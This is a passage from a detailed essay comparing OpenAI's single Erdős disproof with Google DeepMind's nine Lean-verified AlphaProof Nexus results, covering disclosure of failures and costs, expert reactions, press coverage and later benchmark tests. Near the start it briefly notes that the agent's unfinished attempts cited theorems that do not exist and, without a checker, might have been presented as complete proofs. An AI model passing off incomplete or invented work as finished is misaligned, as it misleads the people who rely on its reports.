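Lean's feedback shows where a proof fails, but it doesn't suggest a construction or strategy. Smaller Gemini models got the same feedback and proved none of the nine. For problem 12, Gemini still had to find the idea of giving each block of numbers its own prime. The finished proof would be worth the same to mathematicians if a person had found it by hand.

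The checker does make the search easier, though, because it confirms when a proof is complete and can catch a wrong step before the agent builds on it. Tsoukalas and colleagues point out that in a prose proof, one mistake in an unreviewed step can spread through everything that follows. Bastian is right that a model that gets through a long proof without these warnings has shown it can reason more reliably on its own. DeepMind's failures also support him, because some of the agent's best unfinished attempts relied on theorems that didn't exist, and without Lean it might have presented those attempts as complete.

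But Lean also makes some proofs much harder to produce. Epoch AI describes formalizing a breakthrough as "essentially an entirely separate project". Lean's library lacked a theorem that the unit distance disproof relies on, so the disproof would probably have been beyond DeepMind's agent even if Gemini had thought of the idea. A fair comparison therefore can't simply discount DeepMind's result for using Lean.

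The clearest benefit of Lean is that people can trust the proof sooner. OpenAI's researchers first asked the model to check its own answer, then took it to mathematicians in the company. One of them, Mehtaab Sawhney, first said it was definitely wrong and later gave it a 50% chance of being right. The mathematicians became more convinced after looking for a mistake for about a day and finding none. Checking by hand is manageable for one famous problem, but it would take a great deal of mathematicians' time for hundreds of attempted proofs, most of them wrong. This is the best argument for Bastian's view that DeepMind's method is more scalable, although people still have to write and check the Lean statements.

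Mathematicians can trust a proof without understanding it. The Decoder reports that Terence Tao's test of understanding is whether someone can give a talk about the proof and answer questions. The nine mathematicians who studied OpenAI's proof produced a shorter argument and explained why people had missed it. DeepMind's team also wrote prose versions of proofs, but Lean's verification gave nobody else a reason to do that work.

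In May, only DeepMind's proofs came with a version that a computer could check. Since then, plby has published a Lean proof of OpenAI's disproof in *Erdos90*, a public code repository. Logical Intelligence reports another in *Aleph Prover*, a page about its own proving system.

### OpenAI's other attempts

The word "systematic" is of limited use in distinguishing the two results. Daniel Litt observed in the companion paper that the best autonomous AI mathematics had come from trying whole lists of problems and solving some of them, and OpenAI did this too. On the OpenAI Podcast, its researchers said they had used "a selected subset" of Erdős problems to find the upper limit of the model's ability. They didn't explain how they had selected the problems or what happened on the rest, but they said they had been testing two internal models and had seen correct solutions from both.

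OpenAI published a chart of success rates for the unit distance problem, which rise towards 50% as the models get longer to think. The company chose the problem for this test only after confirming the model's first proof, so the rates don't show how the model would do on another open problem.

DeepMind's paper has similar charts for six of its nine results, with costs in dollars. They show high success rates on easier questions such as the variant of problem 26. Those charts alone would have made DeepMind's agent look far more dependable than it was, because they leave out the 344 questions it failed to answer.

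### Point by point

| Point | OpenAI's disproof | DeepMind's nine results |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | One of the best-known problems in its field | Results on seven less prominent problems, some with earlier papers |
| System | General-purpose model with web access and Python | General-purpose Gemini in a loop with Lean, plus AlphaProof |
| Correctness in May | Mathematicians read the whole proof | Lean checked the proofs, and experts on the team checked the statements |
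| Failures disclosed | No | Yes, 344 of 353, with a sample examined |
| Cost disclosed | No | A few hundred dollars per solved question, but no total |
| Human role | Selected the problems, checked the proof and improved the writing | Wrote and checked the statements, and revised two |
| Access | Proof and abridged reasoning published, but not the model | Proofs, pseudocode and the simplest agent's prompt published, but not the full system |

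The two systems are more alike than the announcements suggest. OpenAI stressed that its model was neither trained specifically for mathematics nor "scaffolded to search through proof strategies". The full agent that DeepMind described a day later closely fits the description of a system with such scaffolding. But DeepMind's simplest agent proved all nine results with just Gemini and Lean, so they didn't require a language model specialized in mathematics either.

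Neither DeepMind nor OpenAI made its experiment easy to repeat. A researcher could build something close to DeepMind's simplest agent from the paper, but running it on all 353 questions would be expensive. The nearest public substitute for the model behind OpenAI's result was GPT-5.5, which needed a hint to find the disproof.

### One important result or a measured success rate

OpenAI's claim to the greater achievement rests on its result's effect on the subject. Specialists had cared about the problem for decades, most had expected the opposite answer, and mathematicians soon used related techniques to settle another well-known question. A collection of smaller results would not have the same effect. OpenAI has been secretive about its model's failures, but the disproof is equally important however many other problems the model failed to solve.

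DeepMind's result is the better guide to what AI can do for a working mathematician. Someone with an open question needs to know the chance of success, the likely cost and whether to believe the answer. DeepMind's paper gives rough figures for the first two, at least for questions already stated in Lean, and anyone can run the checker on its proofs. OpenAI's announcement shows that a remarkable success is possible but gives no way to estimate how often to expect one.

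OpenAI's single result is worth far more as mathematics than DeepMind's nine, but DeepMind ran the more informative experiment. The nine-to-one score reflects neither point, because it ignores the importance of the problems and leaves out the 353.

### Judgements in May and later

Some of the praise that seems to rank OpenAI's result above DeepMind's came before DeepMind's paper and was not about the nine Erdős results. Litt told Scientific American that OpenAI's disproof was the "unique interesting result" AI had produced autonomously so far, and Tim Gowers wrote that no previous AI proof had come close to it.

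Understanding AI compared the two results directly on 28 May. It judged OpenAI's disproof more impressive than the other AI work it had discussed, including DeepMind's nine proofs. But it also likened the disproof to the work of AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that searches for better solutions to optimization problems, because both improve on a known construction. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) is the same article under another headline, so the two count as one opinion. Neither Understanding AI nor Bastian assessed the nine proofs individually.

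By the end of the summer, the gap in importance looked at least as wide. In August, Quanta Magazine called the unit distance disproof the first historically significant proof from an AI model. The magazine covered DeepMind's nine with a sentence of figures and a note that the team had considered only problems already written in formal logic. In September, Adamczewski and Bloom singled out AI's solutions to problems 90, 146 and 183 as a "watershed". Problem 90 is the unit distance problem, and none of the three is among DeepMind's seven. Bloom estimated that by August AI had solved perhaps three to five Erdős problems of the calibre of the 68 he had selected.

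These later judgements were made with hindsight, after AI had solved more famous problems and nine lesser ones no longer stood out. Bloom had also contributed to OpenAI's companion paper. But he had put the unit distance problem in his top ten a month before the disproof, so his high opinion of it can't have come from OpenAI's success.

Adamczewski and Bloom also noted that nobody had selected DeepMind's 353 statements for their mathematical interest. Like DeepMind, they reported every attempt in their own test, but Bloom chose the problems.

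## What outside mathematicians said about the nine proofs

Tsoukalas and colleagues report that Thomas Bloom corrected their reading of problem 741(i), and that users of his site, where the team posted most of the results for discussion, found another way to solve problem 846.

These remarks show that people who knew the subject read at least some of the results closely. But the remarks are about the mathematics, and there is little in them about how much anyone valued the results. Mathematicians published far more opinions about OpenAI's disproof that month, often without mentioning AlphaProof Nexus.

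### What a lack of comment can mean

A short discussion thread on Bloom's site would be weak evidence that nobody cared. Bloom added comments only in August 2025, and Quanta Magazine reports that they were mostly sporadic at first. A problem might attract a single comment giving an example or noting how hard it looked. A long thread wouldn't necessarily show what specialists thought, since the site's most prolific commenter is a software engineer and the fourth most prolific, Wouter van Doorn, works for a customer service company.

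By 2026 mathematicians also had too much to read. Bloom complained to Quanta about papers of 100 to 200 pages that AI had written and checked and no human would ever read. AI solutions to lesser Erdős problems were no longer new by May, and some of the people best able to judge them were losing interest. Noga Alon, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying because "once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore."

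Terence Tao keeps a public list of AI contributions to Erdős problems, but including a contribution doesn't show how important he thinks it is. By August he had stepped away from the Erdős problem community to get on with his own work, so it would mean little if he didn't comment on a particular result.

Mathematicians also had less reason to comment on DeepMind's proofs, because Lean had accepted them and nobody outside DeepMind had to vouch for them. The mathematicians who checked OpenAI's proof, by contrast, had opinions to publish. A lack of comment therefore doesn't suggest that mathematicians doubted DeepMind's proofs.

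Follow-up work gives some indication of a proof's importance, because mathematicians tend to reuse a proof that contains a useful new idea. It is a rough guide, since some good answers close a question and leave nothing to extend. Within days of OpenAI's disproof, people had improved the bound and applied related techniques to other problems. Other researchers also extended the convex optimization theorem in DeepMind's paper, but that result isn't one of the nine.

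### Tao's one or two percent

Before DeepMind's paper appeared, Tao had warned that AI succeeded on only one or two percent of Erdős problems, mostly the easier ones. Bastian was right that DeepMind's rate fits this warning. A 2% success rate would produce about seven successes in 353 attempts, and DeepMind's nine is well within normal variation. An earlier study by Feng and colleagues found a similar rate of 1.9%, though it counted problems whose solutions were already in print. DeepMind's result therefore doesn't show that AI had become much more successful on these problems, but its test was harder because the agent had to write a complete proof in Lean.

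The agent's chance of solving most of the 353 problems was probably close to zero, but it solved a few, such as the variant of problem 26, in a high proportion of repeated attempts. Its low average success rate therefore doesn't show whether it is likely to solve a particular open question.

Tao also warned that the solved problems are mostly easier ones. This is harder to test because nobody graded the 353 problems by difficulty beforehand. DeepMind's agent had a fixed limit on its effort, so the nine it solved were presumably among the easiest for it, though not necessarily for people.

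Tao returned to the subject at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, where, according to Adamczewski and Bloom, he said that evidence of AI's mathematical ability had mostly "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". DeepMind's paper meets his standards better than most such evidence does.

He also complained about what he called contamination, the extent to which the answer to a problem was already in the literature. In the worst case, a model has seen the solution in its training data. At the other extreme, it combines known techniques in a new way, as mathematicians do all the time. Adamczewski and Bloom note that it can be hard to judge where a solution falls between the two. Problems 12 and 846 are hard to judge because existing work came close to answering them, but nothing in DeepMind's paper shows that the agent copied it.

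Adamczewski and Bloom begin their paper with recent examples of AI solving open problems: OpenAI's unit distance disproof, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI's ten results of 1 August. They discuss DeepMind's nine proofs elsewhere but leave them off this list. They may think less of the nine, or they may just have wanted examples of announcements without a known success rate.

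### Publication in *Science*

*Science* published the paper on 8 October, 20 weeks after DeepMind first posted it. Lean had already checked the nine proofs, so peer review can't have added much confidence in them. The referees could usefully ask whether the statements were faithful to Erdős's questions, whether the experiments supported DeepMind's conclusions, and whether the results were interesting enough for the journal.

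*Science* covers every field, so its acceptance of DeepMind's paper is not the same kind of praise as Tim Gowers's view that OpenAI's disproof deserved a place in the *Annals of Mathematics*. The editors of *Science* may have been more interested in DeepMind's method than in any single theorem.

The same issue carried a commentary on the paper. 张 (2026), in *挑战厄多斯难题，批量解决44个开放数学猜想，“深度思维”用AI探索科研级别数学问题*, summarized its conclusion: the era of AI for research-level mathematics has arrived. Few people would have disagreed by October, but much of the evidence had come from other systems. The conclusion would hold even if all nine of DeepMind's problems were minor.

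### Johannes Schmitt's assessment

The most detailed outside opinion also appeared on 8 October, in *KI in der Mathematik* (Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus, 2026), a set of statements to Science Media Center Germany, which collects expert comments for journalists. Johannes Schmitt, of the mathematics department at ETH Zürich, said that he isn't an expert in the fields the proofs belong to, and then gave his impression of how mathematicians had reacted. His statement is therefore better evidence of what other mathematicians thought than of how good the individual proofs are.

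According to Schmitt, some of the solutions made real progress on small questions that human researchers had tried and failed to answer, while others were only partial. Still others had parallels in existing literature that nobody had recognized as a way to prove the result.

He didn't name any problems, but his description fits the nine well. Mathematicians had recently worked on problem 125, the result on problem 138 is partial, and problem 846 has a parallel in earlier work. Problem 12 fits every part of the description, although the headlines about 56 years made it sound much grander than the phrase "small questions" suggests.

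In May, Schmitt considered the paper an interesting data point, but he came to find its results much less relevant than the proofs OpenAI and Anthropic published later in the year. He seems to have written this later assessment before OpenAI's mass release on the night of 6 October, because he predicted that the company would soon publish solutions to over 100 problems, and the editors added a note saying that it had.

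Schmitt called DeepMind's decision to publish the proofs both in Lean and in ordinary mathematical language exemplary. The praise is mostly deserved, although the summary table in the May version misstated one of the results. The prose versions, which people wrote, matter because Schmitt thinks writing up results clearly is one of the things AI still doesn't do very well. He also pointed out that AlphaProof Nexus isn't publicly available.

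Schmitt isn't entirely independent of the paper. Aarhus University reports that he leads a project in which Gergely Bérczi, the paper's only author from outside Google, recently helped develop ProofCouncil, another AI system for research mathematics. This could have made Schmitt kinder to a colleague's work or harder on a competing system. His statement is still worth considering, with some caution, because it includes both praise and criticism and its main points agree with facts in DeepMind's paper.

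### Andreas Thom and Thomas Nikolaus

The German centre also asked the mathematicians Andreas Thom and Thomas Nikolaus for comment. Nikolaus helps organize a seminar on AI and pure mathematics (Mathematics Münster, *Joint Online Seminar*). In its summary of the three statements, the centre reports that the experts see clear progress by AI but don't think current systems can replace people, and that they advise researchers to consider data protection.

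The advice about data protection probably has more to do with a later dispute than with DeepMind's paper. AI companies had announced progress on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and are the subject of a Millennium Prize Problem. Some mathematicians who had used AI systems in their own research on these equations worried that what they had typed in had contributed to the AI's solution. The companies denied this. DeepMind's Erdős results raise less of this concern because the agent started from public problem statements.

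### The Spanish statements

SMC España's *Diseñan AlphaProof Nexus, una nueva herramienta de IA para abordar demostraciones matemáticas* (2026) includes comments from two people who work with AI and data, not in mathematics. Pablo Haya Coll leads language processing at the Instituto de Ingeniería del Conocimiento in Madrid and researches computational linguistics. Josep Curto directs a master's programme in business intelligence and big data at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya. They are well placed to comment on the system, but less so on the mathematical value of the nine problems.

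Haya was the more enthusiastic. He valued the paper less for its individual results than for its method of systematically making powerful mathematical discoveries, which he thought the leading AI laboratories had practically monopolized until then. He called the system's architecture "open".

Haya's point seems to contradict Schmitt, who said that outsiders can't use the system, and Google DeepMind is itself one of the leading laboratories. But his point is reasonable if he meant the simplest agent, which others could build from the paper. That agent is probably more useful to other researchers than the elaborate system in the headlines. "Systematically" is a better description of DeepMind's search than of its results.

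Haya also repeated Tao's reservations about AI mathematics in general. In their view, AI laboratories want to solve as many problems as possible to show off their technology, while mathematicians want to understand more mathematics. Someone who spends months on a problem learns from it even if the attempt fails, and much of that knowledge never appears in the final proof. If AI supplies the proof immediately, nobody gains that knowledge, which Haya, like Tao, considered as valuable as the proof itself.

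The argument is weaker for questions nobody was working on, such as some of the OEIS conjectures, than for problem 125, where Hasler had been studying the gaps that turned out to provide the answer.

Curto was more critical, warning that headlines about AI solving problems unsolved for decades make it easy to get carried away by a story of inevitable progress. He said the paper's dazzling demonstration of technical ability fit a "sadly habitual" pattern in AI.

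### The October press reports

Publication in *Science* led some general news outlets to cover AlphaProof Nexus. On 8 October, the Spanish news agency EFE distributed a story that the Paraguayan newspaper *ABC Color* carried. In Argentina, La Capital published *AlphaProof Nexus, la nueva IA capaz de resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) the next day.

These reports improved on much of the May coverage by including the figure of 353 problems. La Capital also gave the OEIS total of 492. The reports still described the two parts of problem 12 as two problems, and they usually rounded the 56 years to "more than 50". La Capital did not mention Erdős and referred only to 353 problems that had been posed. It quoted the authors' conclusion that AI could become a useful tool for mathematical research, but did not quote any outside mathematician.

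RT en Español, the Russian state broadcaster's Spanish service, did quote an outsider. Its article *Una nueva IA de Google resuelve problemas matemáticos* (2026) used Haya's comment about the method but left out his reservations and all of Curto's statement. It identified Haya only by his university, so readers could easily have taken him for a mathematician. It also misquoted him slightly, changing the paper's "value" to its "true value". The article therefore gives a more favourable impression of expert opinion than the Spanish centre's page does.

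Science Media Center Germany's introduction gave readers far more context. It explained the risk of misformalization and reported how few of the Erdős problems the system had solved. But it said that AlphaProof Nexus does well in combinatorics and number theory because those fields have a large literature, whereas DeepMind's May paper said it was because Lean's library is well developed there. The difference matters for predicting where such a system might succeed next, since a field can have a huge literature with very little of it in Lean.

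### OpenAI's release in the same week

Two days before *Science* published DeepMind's paper, OpenAI released a collection of AI proofs. Spektrum's *KI und Mathematik* counted 372 new results, each reportedly found by a single AI agent from a single prompt. Epoch AI reported over 700 proofs, probably because it counted the same release differently. Even by the lower count, OpenAI had published about 40 times as many results as DeepMind's nine.

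Science Media Center Germany mentioned the release in its introduction and said that AI companies had published proofs on more important problems since May. Its main example was Navier–Stokes, where it said AI had solved a special case but not the full problem. Haya and Spektrum, however, both described that Millennium problem as solved.

Mathematicians responded to OpenAI's release within days. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a post on a blog about AI and mathematics, collected short comments signed by name but without affiliations. Tim Santens found the results "almost unbelievable". He had considered one of them, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, "complete science fiction".

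Roman Sauer recognized his favourite technique in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. "I am stunned," he wrote. The technique replaces a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory. Sauer could judge what the AI had done with it because he had used it himself, whereas Schmitt was describing the general mood about proofs outside his field.

The blog had asked for reactions, and people with strong feelings are more likely to send one in, so we can't infer from the responses what the average mathematician thought. Still, there were over 100 reactions to OpenAI's release, compared with five statements gathered by press centres for DeepMind's paper, which is some evidence that mathematicians were talking more about OpenAI's release that week.

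The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release and complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that people on social media had widely mocked this sentence. He compared the complaint to G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had requested his strange new identities. But he wanted mathematicians and computer scientists to press AI companies to behave better, and to keep human understanding at the centre of research.

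In his statement, Schmitt had discussed similar protests from some mathematicians, who objected to companies using open problems as a testing ground and for publicity, and feared that badly written solutions could hold mathematics back. He disagreed, because he regards mathematical questions as common property that nobody should reserve. The objection about testing and publicity also applies to AlphaProof Nexus, which DeepMind tested and promoted using open problems. The concern about bad writing applies less, because the DeepMind team wrote the proofs up for people to read.

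### Judging May's results in October

Schmitt's statement is useful partly because he gave separate answers for May and October. His October judgement doesn't show that people were wrong to be impressed in May, when they had no later results to compare the proofs with.

In October, RT en Español and La Capital both called AlphaProof Nexus a new AI without mentioning that DeepMind had announced its results in May. Their readers could have concluded that solving nine Erdős problems was about the best AI could do, even though OpenAI had released hundreds of proofs only days earlier.

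Hindsight also affects how difficult the nine problems seem. Problem 12 looks easier now than it did to the mathematicians who missed the simple change to the 1970 construction. What people wrote before the agent found its proofs is a more reliable guide to their difficulty. Hasler and Melfi's paper on problem 125 and Erdős's remark about problem 741(ii) both show that capable people had tried and failed, which supports Schmitt's description of real progress on small questions, at least for those two problems.

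## Later tests on the same problems

In May, the only evidence of how AlphaProof Nexus compared with other AI systems came from DeepMind. Since then, Epoch AI and a team led from Meta have run other systems on many of the same Lean statements and reported both failures and successes. Epoch AI has also tested AI models on Erdős problems that Thomas Bloom chose for being interesting and hard.

### The 492 conjectures with a simpler agent

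The largest of these tests is *OEIS Open*, from August 2026. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI gave general-purpose language models the 492 OEIS conjectures that DeepMind had stated in Lean, with a $50 limit on each. His agent is very simple. It gives the model a command line, a text editor and a tool that shows the remaining time and money, and the model works until it proves or disproves the conjecture or reaches a limit.

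Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the conjectures, or 30%. GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%, against 9% for AlphaProof Nexus.

The comparison is reasonably fair on cost. The three models spent an average of $6 to $10 on each conjecture they resolved, and never more than $47. DeepMind's researchers told Adamczewski that their agent had spent roughly $10 on average and up to about $50 on the hardest few, so it would have lost few of its 44 successes under a $50 limit. These averages leave out the failures. If Opus 4.8 spent the full $50 on every conjecture it failed to resolve, its whole run cost nearly $19,000, or almost $130 per success.

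The comparison is less fair on the choice of model. DeepMind's agent used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released on 19 February. GPT-5.5 came out two months later and Opus 4.8 three months later. Adamczewski didn't run Gemini 3.1 Pro in his own agent, so his scores can't show how much of the improvement came from newer models and how much from the simpler agent.

*OEIS Open* still presents the result as an example of the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. A smaller experiment in the same paper supports that view better. Adamczewski gave the same models a more elaborate agent, which could delegate work to copies of itself, keep notes and maintain a to-do list. On a random sample of 100 conjectures, it did no better than the simple one. Access to 476,000 mathematics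 papers did not help either.

The 147 may also include some proofs of faulty statements. DeepMind's reviewers found no misformalizations among their 44, but Adamczewski did not review the statements he used, and a faulty statement is often easier to prove than the intended one. When he rechecked Opus 4.8's proofs with a second program, its total fell to 144, because five statements had an unusual defect and two proofs that the first program had rejected were valid. But Opus 4.8's lead is too large for misformalization to explain. Even if a fifth of its proofs were of faulty statements, it would have resolved well over twice as many conjectures as DeepMind's agent.

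People who know the sequences are the most likely to notice such errors. Adamczewski presented the results in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (2026) to SeqFan, a mailing list about integer sequences, on the advice of one of the people he had contacted through the OEIS.

Within three months of DeepMind's 44 proofs in May, a publicly available model in a basic loop had produced more than three times as many, so the May result is weak evidence that DeepMind had a special advantage. Success rates rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. At $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of the random sample and GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 43%.

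The higher scores don't make the conjectures more important. Zhi-Wei Sun, a prolific contributor, proposed 37% of them, and nearly half of the conjectures have OEIS entries with no links or references.

### 44 proofs or 38

DeepMind's paper reports 44 OEIS proofs, but according to *OEIS Open* the company's public repository contains only 38. The absence of the other six is unexplained. The team may have forgotten to upload them or had second thoughts about them.

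The discrepancy would lower the success rate only slightly, from 8.9% to 7.7%. It matters more for trust, because nobody outside DeepMind can check a Lean proof that isn't public.

### Six Erdős questions with the same model

In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) used the same model as DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but changed the agent around it, a comparison missing from the OEIS test. They chose the six Erdős questions for which DeepMind had published separate success rates and costs: parts (i) and (ii) of problem 12, and problems 26, 125, 138 and 152. They removed the proofs from DeepMind's public files and hid the answers that the original agent had been free to choose. They then made 16 attempts at each question without internet access.

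Their agent, h1, runs in a loop much like DeepMind's simplest agent, but has better tools. The model edits a Lean file in small steps, receives any errors after each edit and can search Lean's library for useful theorems.

| Agent | One attempt, all six questions | Success rate without problem 125 | Average cost of a success without problem 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's full agent | 71.7% | 76% | $317 |
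| DeepMind's simplest agent | 35.7% | 75.4%, with three attempts | $191 |
| h1 | 68.8% | 82.5% | $121 |

Across all six questions, h1 and DeepMind's full agent did about equally well. The gap of three percentage points means little, because DeepMind ran its full agent only ten times on each question. h1 was almost twice as likely as DeepMind's simplest agent to succeed in a single attempt, though the amount of computing in an attempt can vary greatly between systems.

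DeepMind had already found that its simplest agent could prove all nine results given enough attempts. The new test suggests that much of the full agent's remaining advantage came from making up for the simple agent's weaknesses. An agent with a good connection to Lean and a loop that kept the model working had about the same success rate as the full agent, without AlphaProof, a shared pool of sketches or a model to rank them.

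The instructions also mattered. With a limit of $150 per attempt, one attempt with detailed instructions did better than six with one-line instructions. The detailed instructions include a directive never to give up on a problem just because it is open, along with the story of George Dantzig's homework, which DeepMind had also used. They also explain the tools and the rules for disproofs, so the experiment doesn't show how much the encouragement helped.

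### Why problem 125 drops out

The costs in the table are averages over successful searches only, as in DeepMind's paper. All 16 of h1's attempts at problem 125 ended because Lean took too long to respond. That left no successful searches to average, so Moalla and colleagues compared costs on the other five problems.

Leaving out 125 favours h1, because this is the problem where DeepMind's full agent had its clearest advantage. The full agent proved it in half of its attempts, while ten attempts by the simplest agent had only about a 10% chance of producing a proof. Moalla and colleagues describe the timeouts as a limitation of h1's connection to Lean. The timeouts are therefore not evidence that Gemini was unable to find the argument in a simple loop, but h1 still didn't produce a proof.

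DeepMind's $317 figure excludes the cost of running AlphaProof, so the full agent cost more than that. A fair reading is that h1 was cheaper on five of the problems, and that DeepMind's full agent was the only one of the three that could prove problem 125 with any regularity.

Moalla and colleagues also ran h1 with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol on 236 targets marked as open in Formal Conjectures. It settled eight, or 3.4%, two of them after the researchers had corrected the statements. One is another variant of problem 138. It says that the van der Waerden number W(k), divided by 2^k, increases without limit. The success rate is close to DeepMind's 2.5%, but the targets were different, and the later test was probably harder because other AI systems had already had months to solve the easier problems in the collection.

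### Sixty-eight problems chosen for difficulty

In September, Adamczewski and Bloom, unlike DeepMind, tested five AI models only on the 68 open conjectures that Bloom had selected. He included a problem only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

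GPT-6 Astra nearly had a third success, on problem 1, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős posed the problem in 1931, at the age of 18, and called it "perhaps my first serious problem". He conjectured that the largest member of such a set with n members must be at least some fixed multiple of 2^n. The model disproved this by showing that the largest member can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2^n. The search cost $405, which was over the limit. It got that far only because OpenAI hadn't published the model's prices and the researchers had tracked its spending using those of a cheaper model. They corrected the costs afterwards and didn't count the result.

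In further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, GPT-6 Astra resolved five of the 68 at least once, including problem 1. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per conjecture resolved. The official run cost roughly $10,000 per success, but that average is very uncertain because it is based on only two successes.

DeepMind's nine Erdős results would have cost nearly $12,000 each if every attempt had cost $300. By September, about the same amount could buy a solution to a problem that Bloom considered worthy of a good journal. This is probably the clearest measure of how quickly the May results were surpassed. The improvement came mostly from the model, since Adamczewski and Bloom gave all five models the same agent and only the newest succeeded.

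By 29 October, within two months of the benchmark's announcement, 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved, according to Epoch AI's page for the benchmark. Bloom had chosen these problems as especially hard. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release earlier that month, which the company's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an internal model. The total isn't comparable to GPT-6 Astra's 3%, because it includes solutions from anyone, at any cost.

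### The same models on different problems

GPT-5.5 resolved 26% of the OEIS conjectures for at most $50 each, and none of Bloom's 68 problems for at most $300 each. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of the OEIS sample and none of Bloom's problems. Both tests required complete proofs in Lean, and the budget was larger for Bloom's problems, so the choice of problems is by far the most likely reason for the difference.

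In October, First Proof (2026) gave AI systems ten research problems that mathematicians had already solved in at most 12 pages. GPT-6 Astra answered seven correctly, at a total cost of $36. Expert reviewers graded the answers, which were in ordinary prose, so the model didn't have the extra work of writing Lean. The problems were also known to have short solutions, while an open Erdős problem may not have one.

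DeepMind's 2.5% success rate is hard to interpret for the same reason. Its 353 questions ranged from obscure variants to famous conjectures. All 68 statements in Bloom's selection were still open in August. Fifty of them came from Formal Conjectures, so any of those already there in February must be among DeepMind's 344 failures. It would be unreasonable to hold those failures against the agent or to assume that its nine successes were typical of the list.

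### Tao's four complaints

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) criticizes the evidence for AI mathematics for unreported failures, undisclosed costs, unclear human help and overlap with existing literature. DeepMind's paper reports failures and human help well, but its reporting of costs is mixed, and it can't fully settle whether its results overlap with earlier literature.

The best part of DeepMind's announcement was its reporting of failures. In April, Tao had said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that AI models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". The next month, DeepMind published the number of Erdős and OEIS questions its agent had failed to answer and examined a sample of the unfinished Erdős proofs. Few announcements of AI mathematics had been so open. The later tests would be much less informative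 without those totals for comparison.

DeepMind was less open about cost. Its paper gives the cost of successful searches on the Erdős problems but not of failed ones, so Moalla and colleagues couldn't calculate an average cost per question for DeepMind's agents that included failures. For h1, which had a success rate of 82.5%, they calculated that average as $138. Adamczewski likewise had to ask the authors what their OEIS proofs had cost.

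The paper's claim that nobody helped with the search for the Erdős proofs has become more credible since May. DeepMind had published its simplest agent's prompt, but readers still had to rely on the company's account of the runs. The Meta team then got proofs of five of the six questions from the same model, with its own general instructions and no mathematical hints. DeepMind's success on those five is therefore very unlikely to have depended on secret guidance. The test doesn't support the claim as strongly for problem 125 or for the three results it didn't cover.

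*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang et al., 2026), a survey that Tao co-wrote, distinguishes rebuilding a formal proof from rerunning the process that produced it. Anyone can rebuild DeepMind's published proofs, but nobody outside the company can rerun its full agent. The h1 experiment is therefore the nearest thing to an independent repeat of the search.

The hardest question is how much of each solution already existed, and disclosure alone isn't enough to settle it. Even an open problem may need only a small change to a published argument. This was true of Problem 12, and DeepMind reported the connection in its paper, which is all one could reasonably ask.

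Lean doesn't check whether a proof cites its sources. AI systems often leave out sources even when they write in prose. The reviewers for First Proof judged that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. Someone who knows the subject still has to read the proof and recognize where its ideas came from.

Adamczewski and Bloom also complain that companies seldom test different models on the same problems. DeepMind tried only its own models, but it released the Lean versions of the 492 OEIS conjectures, which let Adamczewski test competitors' models on them three months later.
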